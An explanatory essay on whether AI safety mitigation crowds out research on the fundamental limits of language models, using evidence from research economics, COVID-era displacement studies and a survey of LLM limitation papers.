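# Does AI safety mitigation crowd out research on the fundamental limits of language models?

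## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. LLMs state falsehoods fluently, repeat prejudices from their training data and sometimes help people do harm. Much research goes into mitigation, which means reducing such harms in existing models without replacing their basic design. For example, developers train a model to decline dangerous requests, put filters around it, test it before release and monitor it in use. Other researchers ask whether some failures follow from how LLMs are built or trained, so that more data, greater size or further patching would not remove them. Such a failure is called a fundamental limitation, and fundamental research is the attempt to explain these failures or to find a design that lacks them.

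The claim is that mitigation takes up people, money and attention, and that as a result there is less research on fundamental limitations than there would otherwise have been. This effect is usually called crowding out.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) come close to making this claim in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. They argue that when a model misbehaves, the dominant response is to correct it after training rather than ask why the behaviour arose. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which varied the pictures but left the underlying bias in place. However, the paper does not claim that safety work crowds out other research. The "major blocker" it names is the habit of tuning models to score well on benchmarks (standard tests), which is separate from safety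 work, and it accepts that short-term mitigations are often necessary. It argues that the field neglects the study of training, but does not measure whether mitigation caused the neglect.

### Two neighbouring claims

People often confuse this claim with the complaint that LLMs crowd out other approaches to AI. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, a test on which LLMs then did badly, made that complaint on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 and blamed the hype that OpenAI had set off. He could be right even if nobody did any safety work, since the pressure he described comes from the rush to build LLMs. The two claims also differ on who loses out. A theorist who proves what an LLM can never compute is still working on LLMs, so she is in the favoured group on Chollet's account, but in the neglected group if safety mitigation crowds out research on limits.

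A separate dispute is whether attention to catastrophic risks from AI comes at the expense of work on its present harms. *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), a letter in *Science*, described large AI companies as reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety research grew from 0.5% of them in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found no such trade-off in public opinion. According to the University of Zurich's summary, people stay aware of present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings. That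 study measured public concern, and the effect on research budgets could be quite different.

Most of the work on both sides of that dispute is mitigation. Testing a model for racial bias doesn't change the model's design, and neither does testing whether it will help with biological weapons. Money could move from one to the other without changing the amount of fundamental research.

### Where mitigation acts

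An LLM's architecture is the design of its computation, as distinct from its size, its data or its later training. Most LLMs use the transformer, which passes text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the model use information from other pieces of the text when it processes each piece. Pre-training adjusts the model's internal numbers, using an enormous body of text, until the model predicts each next piece well. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including text its developers do not want it to produce.

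Safety training aims at alignment, which means making a model pursue what its developers or users intend. Yung-Chen Tang, in an article for the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, writes that most such efforts build on two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it towards answers that people rate highly. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) adds two methods related to RLHF. Direct preference optimization trains a model directly on comparisons between answers, and Constitutional AI uses written principles to generate the feedback.

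Once the model is in use, developers add further checks. Guardrails inspect users' inputs, the model's answers and, if the model can act on a computer, the actions it is about to take. A guardrail might look for prompt injection, which is text in a document or web page that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. Monitoring can check an action before it takes effect or afterwards, and Großmann notes that some schemes combine the two to balance delay against the chance to intervene.

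Mitigation mostly acts after pre-training, on a network whose architecture is already settled, but it can also act earlier. Biderman and colleagues suggest that developers could rebalance the training data partway through training if they saw a bias emerging. That would still be mitigation, since the design stays the same, but nobody could do it reliably without knowing how biases form during training, and the paper says this knowledge is missing.

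### Three meanings of "fundamental limitation"

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses "fundamental limits" for failures that greater scale cannot overcome. Its examples include hallucination (a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported), poor use of long documents, and reasoning that breaks down on unfamiliar problems. It attributes the reasoning failures to training, in which models learn to predict the next piece of text and are not rewarded for sound reasoning as such. If that is right, a different training objective might help even without replacing the transformer. The word "fundamental" therefore tells us little unless we know where a limit comes from, and researchers use it for limits with at least three different origins.

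Some limits are mathematical and apply to every computer program. The standard example is the halting problem: Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) applies this result to LLMs by contradiction. If a model's error on such questions always stayed below a threshold, set in the proof under the natural logarithm of 2, the model would always give the right answer a probability above one half. Anyone could then decide whether any program halts by taking the model's more probable answer, which Turing showed to be impossible. The model must therefore go wrong on infinitely many inputs, though this does not show how often it errs on the questions people actually ask. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a broader theorem,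 that any computable LLM will hallucinate, and concludes that neither better training nor better architecture could remove the problem entirely. Fundamental research can describe limits that apply to all programs but cannot remove them, since they would also apply to whatever might replace LLMs.

Other limits come from the transformer architecture. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps before it must produce output. This limits state tracking, such as following the values of several variables through a computer program line by line. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that no transformer of fixed depth can track state over arbitrarily long programs if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds. The conjecture is that TC⁰, a class of problems solvable by circuits of constant depth, is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits may grow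 deeper as the input grows. Recurrent networks, an older design that carries a running memory forward, can track state but have trouble recalling details because their memory is bounded. A hybrid of the two designs can represent both state tracking and recall.

However, the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer can solve far more problems when it writes out its intermediate steps. With T written steps, it can simulate any logical circuit of size T. The limit applies in full only to a model that must answer at once. It is also unclear how much the limit explains the failures of working systems. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes relating such formal results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge.

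A third group of limits comes from learning from text, whatever the architecture. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, borrow an example from Wittgenstein. A builder shouts "Slab!" and means "Bring me the stone slab", which his workmates understand because they can see the building site. Write M for the meaning the speaker intends, U for the words and C for the context. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who has only the words is

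H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the context, which Cheng and Cotterell assume is usually small. The second term is the information the context would have added. Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates remaining uncertainty to unavoidable error, then limits how often anyone can recover the meaning from the words alone. This limit applies even to a perfect learner with infinite data.

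This limit applies to readers who lack context, however, and the paper counts the earlier conversation as context, so a chatbot that has that conversation already has some of the context the theorem assumes is missing. Philosophers dispute the wider idea that text cannot teach meaning. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews the replies. Piantadosi and Hill, for example, locate meaning in the relations among a system's internal states. If they are right, a model could learn some important aspects of meaning from text alone.

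### Three strengths of "crowding out"

"Crowding out" can mean that research on fundamental limits falls as a share of all LLM research, or that the amount of it falls. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers on LLMs in one year, 30 of them on fundamental limits and 10 on mitigation, and some years later publish 1,000, with 200 on limits and 400 on mitigation. The share on limits has fallen from 30% to 20%, but the number of papers on limits has grown more than sixfold, so these counts could support the claim only in the first sense. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example: the number of arXiv papers on LLM limitations grew more than 28-fold while the share of them on generalisation fell from around 35% to 20%.

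To measure mitigation's effect, we need to know something neither figure shows, which is how many papers on limits researchers would have written if mitigation had stayed small. The published record contains 200 papers whatever the answer is. If the answer is 300, mitigation reduced the total by 100 papers, and the two lines of research are substitutes, meaning that more of one leads to less of the other. If the answer is 150, mitigation added 50 papers, perhaps through new funding or better tools, and the two are complements.

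Only this counterfactual version is a causal claim, and it can be true while both the share and the amount are rising. A fall in the amount would not prove it, because researchers also leave a topic when they have solved it or when a company hires them to build products.

### Sorting real projects

A toxicity filter is clearly mitigation, because it leaves the model it checks unchanged. *Foundation Models as Guardrails* (Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems of this kind, in which a separate model checks inputs and outputs for harmful content.

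A new memory design like the one *Olmo Hybrid* describes is fundamental research because it changes the architecture to escape a limit of the transformer. It addresses only that limit, so a hybrid model trained only on text still lacks whatever cannot be learned from text.

A study of why models hallucinate could count as safety mitigation, research on fundamental limits, or both. It might produce a better training method or a proof that no training method can eliminate hallucination. Official and academic sources classify hallucination differently. In a March 2026 press release, the UK government listed it among the longstanding problems in how AI works that its new laboratory for high-risk research would take on. Kostikova and colleagues group it with security risks and alignment, as a topic related to safety and controllability.

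Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output, is the hardest to classify because it can both help developers catch a dangerous model and explain why a class of models fails. Silva's definition of safety research includes work on interpreting highly capable systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, instead contrasts interpretability with safety mitigation and warns that heavy investment in it may divert resources from safety training and other safeguards with quicker effects. Biderman and colleagues think most interpretability research is not yet fundamental enough. In their view, it describes what a finished model computes but seldom examines why training produced that computation, partly because companies' production needs and anxieties about advanced AI push researchers towards explaining particular outputs.

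Researchers disagree about what counts as making a model safer. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the dangers of incompetent systems from those of highly competent but badly directed ones. Better memory or sounder reasoning reduces the first kind of danger, but people who fear that AI will escape human control may object to such improvements because they make the system more competent. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes a similar dispute over alignment. On one view, alignment concerns only how well people can direct a system, which is separate from what the system can do. On another, alignment means satisfying human preferences, a goal so broad that it amounts to building a generally intelligent machine and would include almost any advance in AI.

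These disagreements change the numbers. If Silva had counted the interpretability papers as fundamental research instead of mitigation, mitigation would look smaller and fundamental research larger, even though researchers were doing the same work.

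## When does one line of research displace another?

Mitigation can reduce research on fundamental limits only if both need a resource whose supply is fixed or grows slowly. In AI that could be researchers, money, computing power, space at conferences or public attention. Each can be scarce in one place and plentiful in another. A philanthropist who funds safety tests but would never have funded theory takes no money from theorists. But if a university department with one vacancy hires a safety researcher instead of a theorist, it employs one fewer theorist than it would have otherwise.

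### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people do research on LLMs. Of these, 100 study fundamental limits, 50 work on mitigation and 850 do other things, such as making models faster or more useful. Funders then pay for 200 more mitigation positions. The effect on limits research depends on who fills them.

If the recruits come evenly from the 950 people who do not already work on mitigation, about 21 of them (200 × 100/950) will be limits researchers, leaving 79 people studying limits. If the recruits are all newcomers, such as physicists or recent graduates who would not otherwise have worked on LLMs, 100 people still study limits, but their share of the field falls from 10% to 8.3% because there are now 1,200 researchers.

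Some mitigation projects also teach us about the limits of language models. For example, a study of why models hallucinate might do this. If one in ten of the newcomers' projects does, research on limits gains the equivalent of 20 people.

| Who takes the 200 posts | People on limits, or equivalent | All researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (before the funding) | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Existing researchers, drawn evenly | 79 | 1,000 | 7.9% |
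| Newcomers | 100 | 1,200 | 8.3% |
| Newcomers, one project in ten also on limits | 120 | 1,200 | 10% |
| Existing researchers, one project in ten also on limits | 99 | 1,000 | 9.9% |

In the last row the loss of people and the gain from overlapping projects almost cancel out. More generally, let d be the fraction of posts that go to existing researchers and s the fraction of new mitigation projects that also bear on limits. Then

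change in limits research = 200s − 200d × (100/950).

The change is negative only if s is less than about 0.105d. If half the posts go to newcomers, an overlap of just over 5% prevents any loss. So mitigation can appear to shrink or enlarge limits research, depending on whether interpretability counts as fundamental research.

The even draw is also an assumption. If limits researchers were three times as likely as other people to take the new posts, perhaps because their skills suit the work, 52 would leave and 48 would remain. But their old employers might replace them. Limits research would then recover after a delay, and the lasting damage would depend on how good the replacements were.

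### Researchers and their pay

One line of research can draw people away from another only if the supply of suitable researchers grows slowly when demand rises. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that this was true of American science. Most research and development (R&D) spending goes to salaries, and few people can become physicists quickly when pay rises, so extra government money partly raises the wages of existing scientists. Using pay records from a national household survey, Goolsbee found that federal R&D spending raised scientists' wages significantly, and concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high.

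The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Pay rose substantially for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose skills the defence industry needed, but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers. This pattern supports Goolsbee's explanation, since a general rise in engineers' pay would have reached both groups.

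Higher wages can displace research even when no funder moves money. Suppose a theory group has $1 million a year for salaries and pays ten researchers $100,000 each. If safety laboratories bid salaries up to $110,000, the group can afford only nine. Goolsbee's example was a computer manufacturer that received no federal money but had to pay more for electrical engineers because the government was hiring them.

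However, Goolsbee measured wages and inferred the loss of private research from them. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), from a Washington think tank that favours such funding, cites later studies that point the other way. In one, each extra dollar in the stock of government R&D led to another 27 cents of private R&D investment. The proposed explanation is that companies build on publicly funded discoveries, which makes their own research more productive. This doesn't fully answer Goolsbee, because part of the extra 27 cents could be higher wages. But both effects could be real, with wages rising soon after the money arrives and useful discoveries following years later.

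The wage effect is probably weaker for AI safety than it was for defence. The Pentagon accounted for more than half of federal R&D spending during the Cold War, so it could affect pay across a whole profession. Safety papers are still a small minority in Silva's count, and companies that build products compete for the same researchers, so safety hiring probably has little effect on wages overall. It could still have a large effect on wages in a narrow specialism, such as the few hundred people who might be able to prove theorems about transformers, if safety laboratories particularly wanted to hire them.

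### The cost of changing topic

In the worked example, researchers switched topics easily. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to get real scientists to switch. The study used funding calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Each call set aside money, typically $2–3 million, for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children.

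Myers compared each scientist's earlier work with the aims of each funding call and looked at who applied. If scientists pass up a generous call far from their usual subject and apply for a smaller one close to it, their choices can be used to estimate how much money they would want to change direction. Myers's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), a summary for general readers, estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change the content of their work by 30%, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a change of one standard deviation, which it described as a small difference in practice, would require a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The American Economic Association, which published the final paper, notes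 that closeness to past work affected the decision to apply much more than money did.

Myers also tested how the grants affected the winners. Proposals of equal quality sometimes had different chances of success because the NIH had more money for some than for others. Comparing these applicants separates the effect of a grant from the tendency of better scientists to win more grants. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. Since winners' total output rose, at least some of the targeted work could have added to what they would have written anyway.

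Changing topic may also make a scientist's work less influential. Hill and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) found that the further researchers' new work departed from their previous work, the less impact it had, an effect they call the pivot penalty. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a published review of the research, praised the data but called the benefits of changing topic under-explored. The reviewer suggested that the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer might each explain part of the penalty.

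These results make Goolsbee's mechanism harder to apply to two neighbouring topics. If researchers are scarce but rarely change topic, money for mitigation will mostly raise the pay of people who already work on it. Mitigation will draw many people away from limits research only if researchers are scarce overall and can easily move between the two.

Switching topics is probably easier in AI than in biomedicine. Myers attributes the high cost of switching partly to biomedical scientists' long and specialised training. Someone who studies what transformers cannot compute already knows the models that a safety team tests, though switching would be harder for someone whose work consists entirely of proofs. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for AI.

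Doctoral students have no established topic to leave. Those who want to work on LLMs can easily choose either safety or limits, and may then spend a career on that first choice. Mitigation could therefore reduce limits research over ten years by attracting students, even if no established researcher switches.

### Money, and the lesson of COVID-19

Money for mitigation displaces money for limits research when both come from one budget and the funder would otherwise have spent some of the mitigation money on limits. A separate appropriation for safety does not necessarily have this effect. Funding can also fall in one field while it grows in another without any transfer between them. Cancer Research UK, for example, cut $54 million from its research funding during the COVID-19 pandemic because its fundraising had collapsed.

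The COVID-19 pandemic is still the best natural experiment on displacement, because demand for one kind of research rose enormously within weeks for reasons unrelated to the state of other fields. In *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research in the life sciences*, Riccaboni and Verginer (2022) analysed 3.6 million papers published in 2019 and 2020 under 28,318 medical subject headings. They rated each heading by the share of its 2020 papers that also carried a COVID-19 heading, which was 96% for ageusia (loss of taste), for example. The number of papers under the most closely related headings rose about 6.5-fold on average, while the number on unrelated subjects fell by 10–12%.

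The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another:

effect = (related after − related before) − (unrelated after − unrelated before).

This shows how much COVID-related subjects gained relative to the rest. The 10–12% fall, however, is only the second bracket, which compares unrelated subjects with their own past. Laboratories worldwide closed that year, so the figure combines any displacement with the effects of lockdown. Journals also published COVID-19 papers faster than others, which made the 2020 shift in publications look larger than the shift in research itself.

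The grants give somewhat better evidence that money moved. Under the headings most closely related to COVID-19, the number of papers listing a grant from before 2019 roughly tripled. Funders could not have awarded those grants to study COVID-19, though some of the grants presumably supported highly relevant work on other coronaviruses.

Farji-Brener and Amador-Vargas (2023), in *Collateral damage*, tried to separate the effects of displacement on research from those of lockdown. They reasoned that if COVID-19 had taken resources from other medical research, that research should have suffered more than research in subjects such as chemistry. They counted articles from 2015 to 2021 for 14 medical keywords and 14 non-medical ones, excluding papers that mentioned COVID-19. In the pandemic years, the growth rate of article counts fell below its earlier range for six of the medical keywords and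 ten of the non-medical ones. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

This makes lockdown a more likely explanation for much of the fall, but it doesn't rule out displacement. With only 28 keywords, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Many papers published in 2020 and 2021 also reported experiments from before the pandemic, so any displacement might have shown up only in later publications. The researchers suggest that medicine may also have done no worse than other fields because the NIH received extra money for COVID-19, so it didn't have to take all its COVID-19 funding from existing programmes.

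Clinical trials appear to show even less displacement. Agarwal and Gaule (2021), in *What Drives Innovation?*, counted new trials worldwide and found that up to half of those in the first months of the pandemic targeted COVID-19. Yet the total number of new trials rose by 38% in 2020. *What does Covid-19 research and development response tell about innovation*, a shorter article by the same economists, puts the fall in trials for other diseases at less than 2%. Public institutions ran 70% of the COVID-19 trials, which suggests that governments and universities found capacity that the drug market had not used.

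Riccaboni and Verginer, by contrast, found that publications on clinical trials in unrelated subjects fell by 24%. The two results are compatible because the first is a count of trials that began in 2020, while the second is a count of papers, most of which described trials that began earlier. A count of new trials also doesn't subtract those that start and then stop, and sponsors had suspended about 1,200 trials by July 2020. A 2% fall understates the loss if the number of trials for other diseases would have grown in a normal year.

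The main lesson of COVID-19 for AI is that a field can expand very quickly without an equal loss elsewhere if new money comes with it and institutions have spare capacity. The pandemic is a less reliable guide to how much displacement to expect, because scientists can't keep up emergency overtime for a decade. AI safety has grown over several years, which should reduce displacement by giving newcomers time to train. But it also gives students time to choose safety over other subjects, which a study of 2020 could not have detected.

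### Computing power and conference space

Some research on limits needs much less computing power than the rest. A theorist can prove with pencil and paper that a transformer cannot compute something. Testing a new architecture, such as the hybrid in *Olmo Hybrid*, requires training a model and comparing it with a transformer trained on the same data. Safety training and testing also need computing power.

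Mitigation displaces limits research only if the owner of the computers has no spare capacity and takes the computing time from limits research. Suppose a company reserves 1,000 chips for research and its safety team asks for 100 more. The company could take them from an experiment on a new architecture, from a team improving its chatbot, or from outside the research budget. Only the first choice displaces fundamental research. A university that rents its chips could also afford less computing time if safety work raised rental prices, the same effect Goolsbee found for wages, but safety work would have to be a large enough part of total demand to do so.

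Safety papers can displace other papers at a conference if the organisers limit the number they accept. If a conference has room for 1,000 papers and accepts 100 more on safety, it must accept 100 fewer on other subjects. If the organisers accept a fixed percentage of submissions instead, more safety submissions make the conference bigger. A shortage of reviewers could still harm theoretical research, because a theoretical paper needs a reviewer who can check its proofs and may be judged less fairly by one who cannot.

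There is some evidence that COVID-19 research displaced other subjects from prominent journals. Riccaboni and Verginer found that papers on unrelated subjects fell by 10–12%, or by 16–19% when each paper was weighted by how often its journal's articles were cited. They suggest that leading journals may have favoured COVID-19. The number of unrelated papers in PubMed Central, a free online archive, did not fall. So the pandemic may have reduced other subjects' presence in leading journals more than their total output, although journals also changed their free-access policies that year.

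AI researchers can post a paper online the same day a conference rejects it, so a shortage of conference places need not prevent the research. The shortage would reduce later research on the limits of language models if universities hired people with more conference papers and researchers in that area had fewer. Showing displacement through conferences therefore requires evidence not only that safety papers increased, but also that the conference capped the number of papers it accepted and rejected some papers on limits.

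### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi ran the most direct test of whether attention to one AI problem reduces attention to another. Their three online experiments had about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

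Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms, which still worried people more. Because the researchers assigned the headlines, differences in prior beliefs are unlikely to explain the result. Gilardi, quoted by the University of Zurich, concluded that public discussion should not be "either-or".

Even so, the result is weak evidence about research agendas, because a person can become more worried about catastrophe without becoming less worried about bias, whereas a funder with $10 million cannot spend the same money on both problems. An experiment that better resembled a research budget would have to ask participants to divide a fixed sum between the two problems, and would preferably recruit programme officers or doctoral students. The experiments also measured the effect of reading a few headlines, whereas researchers choose their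 topics over years and respond to jobs, grants and colleagues. No one asked participants whether they still cared why LLMs fail at certain kinds of reasoning.

An analysis posted on an internet forum in late 2023 examined the same dispute with real-world data. Public interest in existential risk, the risk that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, had jumped that spring after the release of GPT-4 and several open letters. The author, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about existential risk, asked whether interest in present harms had then fallen.

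Google searches for most of the present harms and their best-known critics were as high as before or higher. To account for rising interest in AI as a whole, the paper used a statistical model in which that interest affected both kinds of search. In this model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of the same size in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

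The post also looked at funding and policy. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to existential risk. The author counted this as weak evidence for displacement, though the author thought an international meeting had good reason to concentrate on global dangers.

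The author admitted that each piece of evidence was weak and that the statistical model was probably wrong, since other events could have affected both kinds of search. A few months is also too short for foundations to change their plans. The boom in AI after the release of ChatGPT could also have raised interest in every AI topic at once, hiding any loss of attention to present harms. It could likewise hide a loss of attention in any count of research on LLM limits since 2022.

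### How to test for displacement in AI

The best data would follow individual researchers before and after a sudden change in funding. Suppose a funder announces a large programme for mitigation and receives more good applications than it can fund. If it chose among equally good applicants by lottery, winners and losers would differ only by chance. Where funders do not use lotteries, Myers's comparison of applicants with similar scores but different odds of funding would be the second-best method.

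Researchers could then read everything the applicants published in the five years before and after the decision, and count the papers on limits without knowing who had won. Suppose both groups averaged two such papers per person a year before the programme. If losers then write 1.8 and winners write 1.0, the programme has reduced winners' output by 0.8 papers per person a year. If winners write 2.3 instead, mitigation funding has helped research on limits. The study should report the result both with and without interpretability counted as fundamental research, because winners might only have changed how they describe their work.

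The count should also continue long enough to show whether grant winners return to their old topics, because a temporary diversion would be much less serious than a permanent one. In Myers's study, the effects of a grant faded after four to five years.

But a study of applicants would miss effects on people who never applied. A winner's old department might hire a new theorist, so that the field loses nobody. Or the programme might raise salaries everywhere, so that a theory group whose members had never heard of it could afford one fewer post. To find such effects, researchers would need to compare groups of universities where many staff could win the money with groups where few could. They would also need to know what new doctoral students work on and what other offers they received, since many students who might have studied limits will never have published on the subject.

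It is difficult to find a comparison group that the change in funding has not affected. The COVID-19 studies had a similar problem because the pandemic also affected other medical subjects, so Farji-Brener and Amador-Vargas used chemistry and engineering instead. A worldwide rise in safety funding would leave few AI researchers unaffected. A programme open to only one country, or only some universities, would be easier to study. Even then, researchers would need employment records to distinguish theorists who moved to mitigation from those who left for product teams in the same year.

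*Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on publication dynamics and non-COVID-19 research production*, a study of ten leading medical journals, used a method that could be applied to AI conferences. It extended the 2019 publication trend into 2020 to estimate how many papers on other subjects the journals would have published without the pandemic. Applying this to AI would require several years of earlier data, as well as the rejected submissions. If researchers studying the limits of language models submitted as many papers as before but the conference accepted fewer, lack of space could be the reason. If they submitted fewer, the cause lies in what people chose to study or could get funding for.

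Computing records could show directly whether safety work had displaced work on new architectures within a single laboratory. The records would need to cover who asked for chips, who received them and which experiments the laboratory postponed. Companies and universities that run shared computers probably have much of this information already, but they would have to release it.

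## What do counts of published papers show?

Employment and computing records are mostly private, but anyone can count published papers. Counts can show how fast safety research has grown, and whether papers on the limits of LLMs have declined in number or only as a share of a growing field. They can't show how many of those papers would have been written if safety research had not grown, so at best they put bounds on the amount of crowding out.

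### A survey of research on LLM limitations

Kostikova and colleagues surveyed research on what LLMs do badly, starting from 245,835 papers dated January 2022 to March 2025. Most of these, 227,257, came from arXiv's language, machine learning, artificial intelligence and computer vision categories. Researchers post papers on arXiv, often before peer review. The other 18,578 had passed peer review at leading venues for language research. Kostikova and colleagues label this group "ACL", after the Association for Computational Linguistics, although it also includes papers from ICLR, a general machine learning conference.

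The team first kept only papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of 90 keywords, such as "instruction tuning" or "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training). That left 64,110 papers. An LLM, Llama-3.1-70B, then rated each abstract from 0 to 5 for how much it discussed the limitations of LLMs. The team counted the 14,648 papers rated 3 or higher as limitation research. Of these, 12,261 came from arXiv and 2,387 from the ACL group.

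To check the ratings, four people rated a sample of 445 papers. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On a version that penalises large disagreements more heavily, the model scored 0.74 against the human ratings, and the human raters scored 0.75 against one another. The model was about as reliable as another person, although its ratings tended to indicate more discussion of limitations than people's did. The check is weaker because only one person, a master's student, rated 195 of the papers.

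The survey counts both mitigation and fundamental research as limitation research, and its ratings do not separate the two, which matters for the question of displacement. A 3 means that the abstract discusses a limitation in some detail but is mainly about something else, often a proposed fix. Half of the 14,648 papers received a 3, and only 559 received a 5, for abstracts entirely about limitations. High ratings also went to both kinds of research. One of the examples that the team gave the model, a paper on attacking software that detects machine-written text, has a 4. Among the human-rated examples, a study that found transformers are poor at combining subtasks they have already learned, and proved a related theorem about how much data some models need, has a 5. By the definitions used here, the first paper is mitigation and the second is fundamental research.

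### Which limitations gained attention

Kostikova and colleagues sorted the papers by topic in two ways. One method, HDBSCAN with BERTopic, converts the passages about limitations into lists of numbers, groups passages with similar numbers, and gives each paper at most one topic. The other, LLooM, uses an LLM to propose topics and then check whether each one applies to each paper, so a paper can have several. Papers on arXiv had 1.8 topics on average.

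The main trends come from LLooM. The table gives each topic's share of limitation papers on arXiv and whether the other method found the same trend. The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper can have several topics.

| Topic | 2022 | Late 2024 or early 2025 | Trend under the other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | about 35% | about 20% | Not compared |
| Bias and fairness | nearly 25% at its peak | about 13% | Flat |
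| Reasoning | 20–30% | 20–30% | Flat |
| Security | about 9% | about 11% | Rising, but not significantly |
| Alignment | Lower, after a dip | about 18% | Not compared |
| Multimodality (handling images as well as text) | about 2% | nearly 10% | Rising |

Under LLooM, the falls in generalisation and bias and the rises in security, alignment and multimodality were all statistically significant. The test was for a steady rise or fall from quarter to quarter.

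These figures partly fit the claim that mitigation crowds out research on limits. The shares for security and alignment, which are mostly mitigation subjects, both rose. The share for generalisation, a model's ability to cope with material unlike its training data, fell, and this is a plausible fundamental limitation. But reasoning is at least as good an example, and its share held steady. Bias is mostly a mitigation subject, yet its share fell almost as much as generalisation's. Multimodality gained about eight percentage points, compared with two for security, and developers would have needed to study it regardless of their concern for safety. The spread of LLMs into new uses could explain much of the change.

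The fall in generalisation is also less certain than it looks. Its share was flat in the ACL group under both methods. On arXiv, the evidence for a decline comes from one method and starts from a period when most topics had fewer than 100 papers. The category also includes work that may have little to do with the limits of LLMs. One of its representative papers is about prompting a model when no worked examples from the right subject are available, a practical problem that need not reveal anything about those limits.

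In the ACL group as a whole, the mix of topics was mostly stable. The only significant trend under LLooM was a rise in papers on long documents and conversations, from around 2% to a peak of 10%. The share of papers on bias fell from about 17% to 10%, but this drop was not significant. The ACL group is much smaller than the arXiv collection, so a moderate shift would be harder to detect. The two methods also agreed less often about trends in the ACL group.

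People also found the categories hard to apply. Two experts used LLooM's categories to sort 60 of the arXiv papers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.53 with each other and about 0.5 with the automated sorting. Changes of two or three percentage points, such as the rise in the share of papers on security, so deserve little weight. Larger changes are harder to dismiss, but they cover a period that ended in March 2025.

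### How a topic's share can fall while its paper count multiplies

Kostikova and colleagues report that limitation papers on arXiv increased by a factor of 28. This sounds like a rise in the number of papers, but it is more likely to be a rise in their share of all the arXiv papers collected. The share of papers on LLMs grew nearly eightfold. Within those, the proportion on limitations rose from about 10% to about a third. Multiplying the two increases gives

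8 × (33/10) ≈ 26,

which is close to 28. If this reading is right, the number of limitation papers grew even faster, because arXiv was growing too. The survey collected about 13,200 arXiv papers per quarter in 2022 and 22,791 in the first quarter of 2025, or 1.7 times as many. Limitation papers would then have multiplied by nearly 50.

The same method shows what happened to generalisation. In general,

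growth in a topic's papers = growth in the total × (new share ÷ old share).

Based on the survey's rounded figures, the number of papers on generalisation grew an estimated 27-fold, since the total number of limitation papers grew nearly 50-fold while the share on generalisation fell from 35% to 20%. Even if limitation papers grew only 28-fold, those on generalisation still grew about 16-fold.

| Generalisation papers on arXiv | Early 2022 | Early 2025 |
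|---|---|---|
| As a share of limitation papers | 35% | 20% |
| As a share of LLM papers | 3.5% | about 6% |
| As a share of all papers collected | about 0.1% | just under 2% |
| Number per quarter | under 20 | about 400 |

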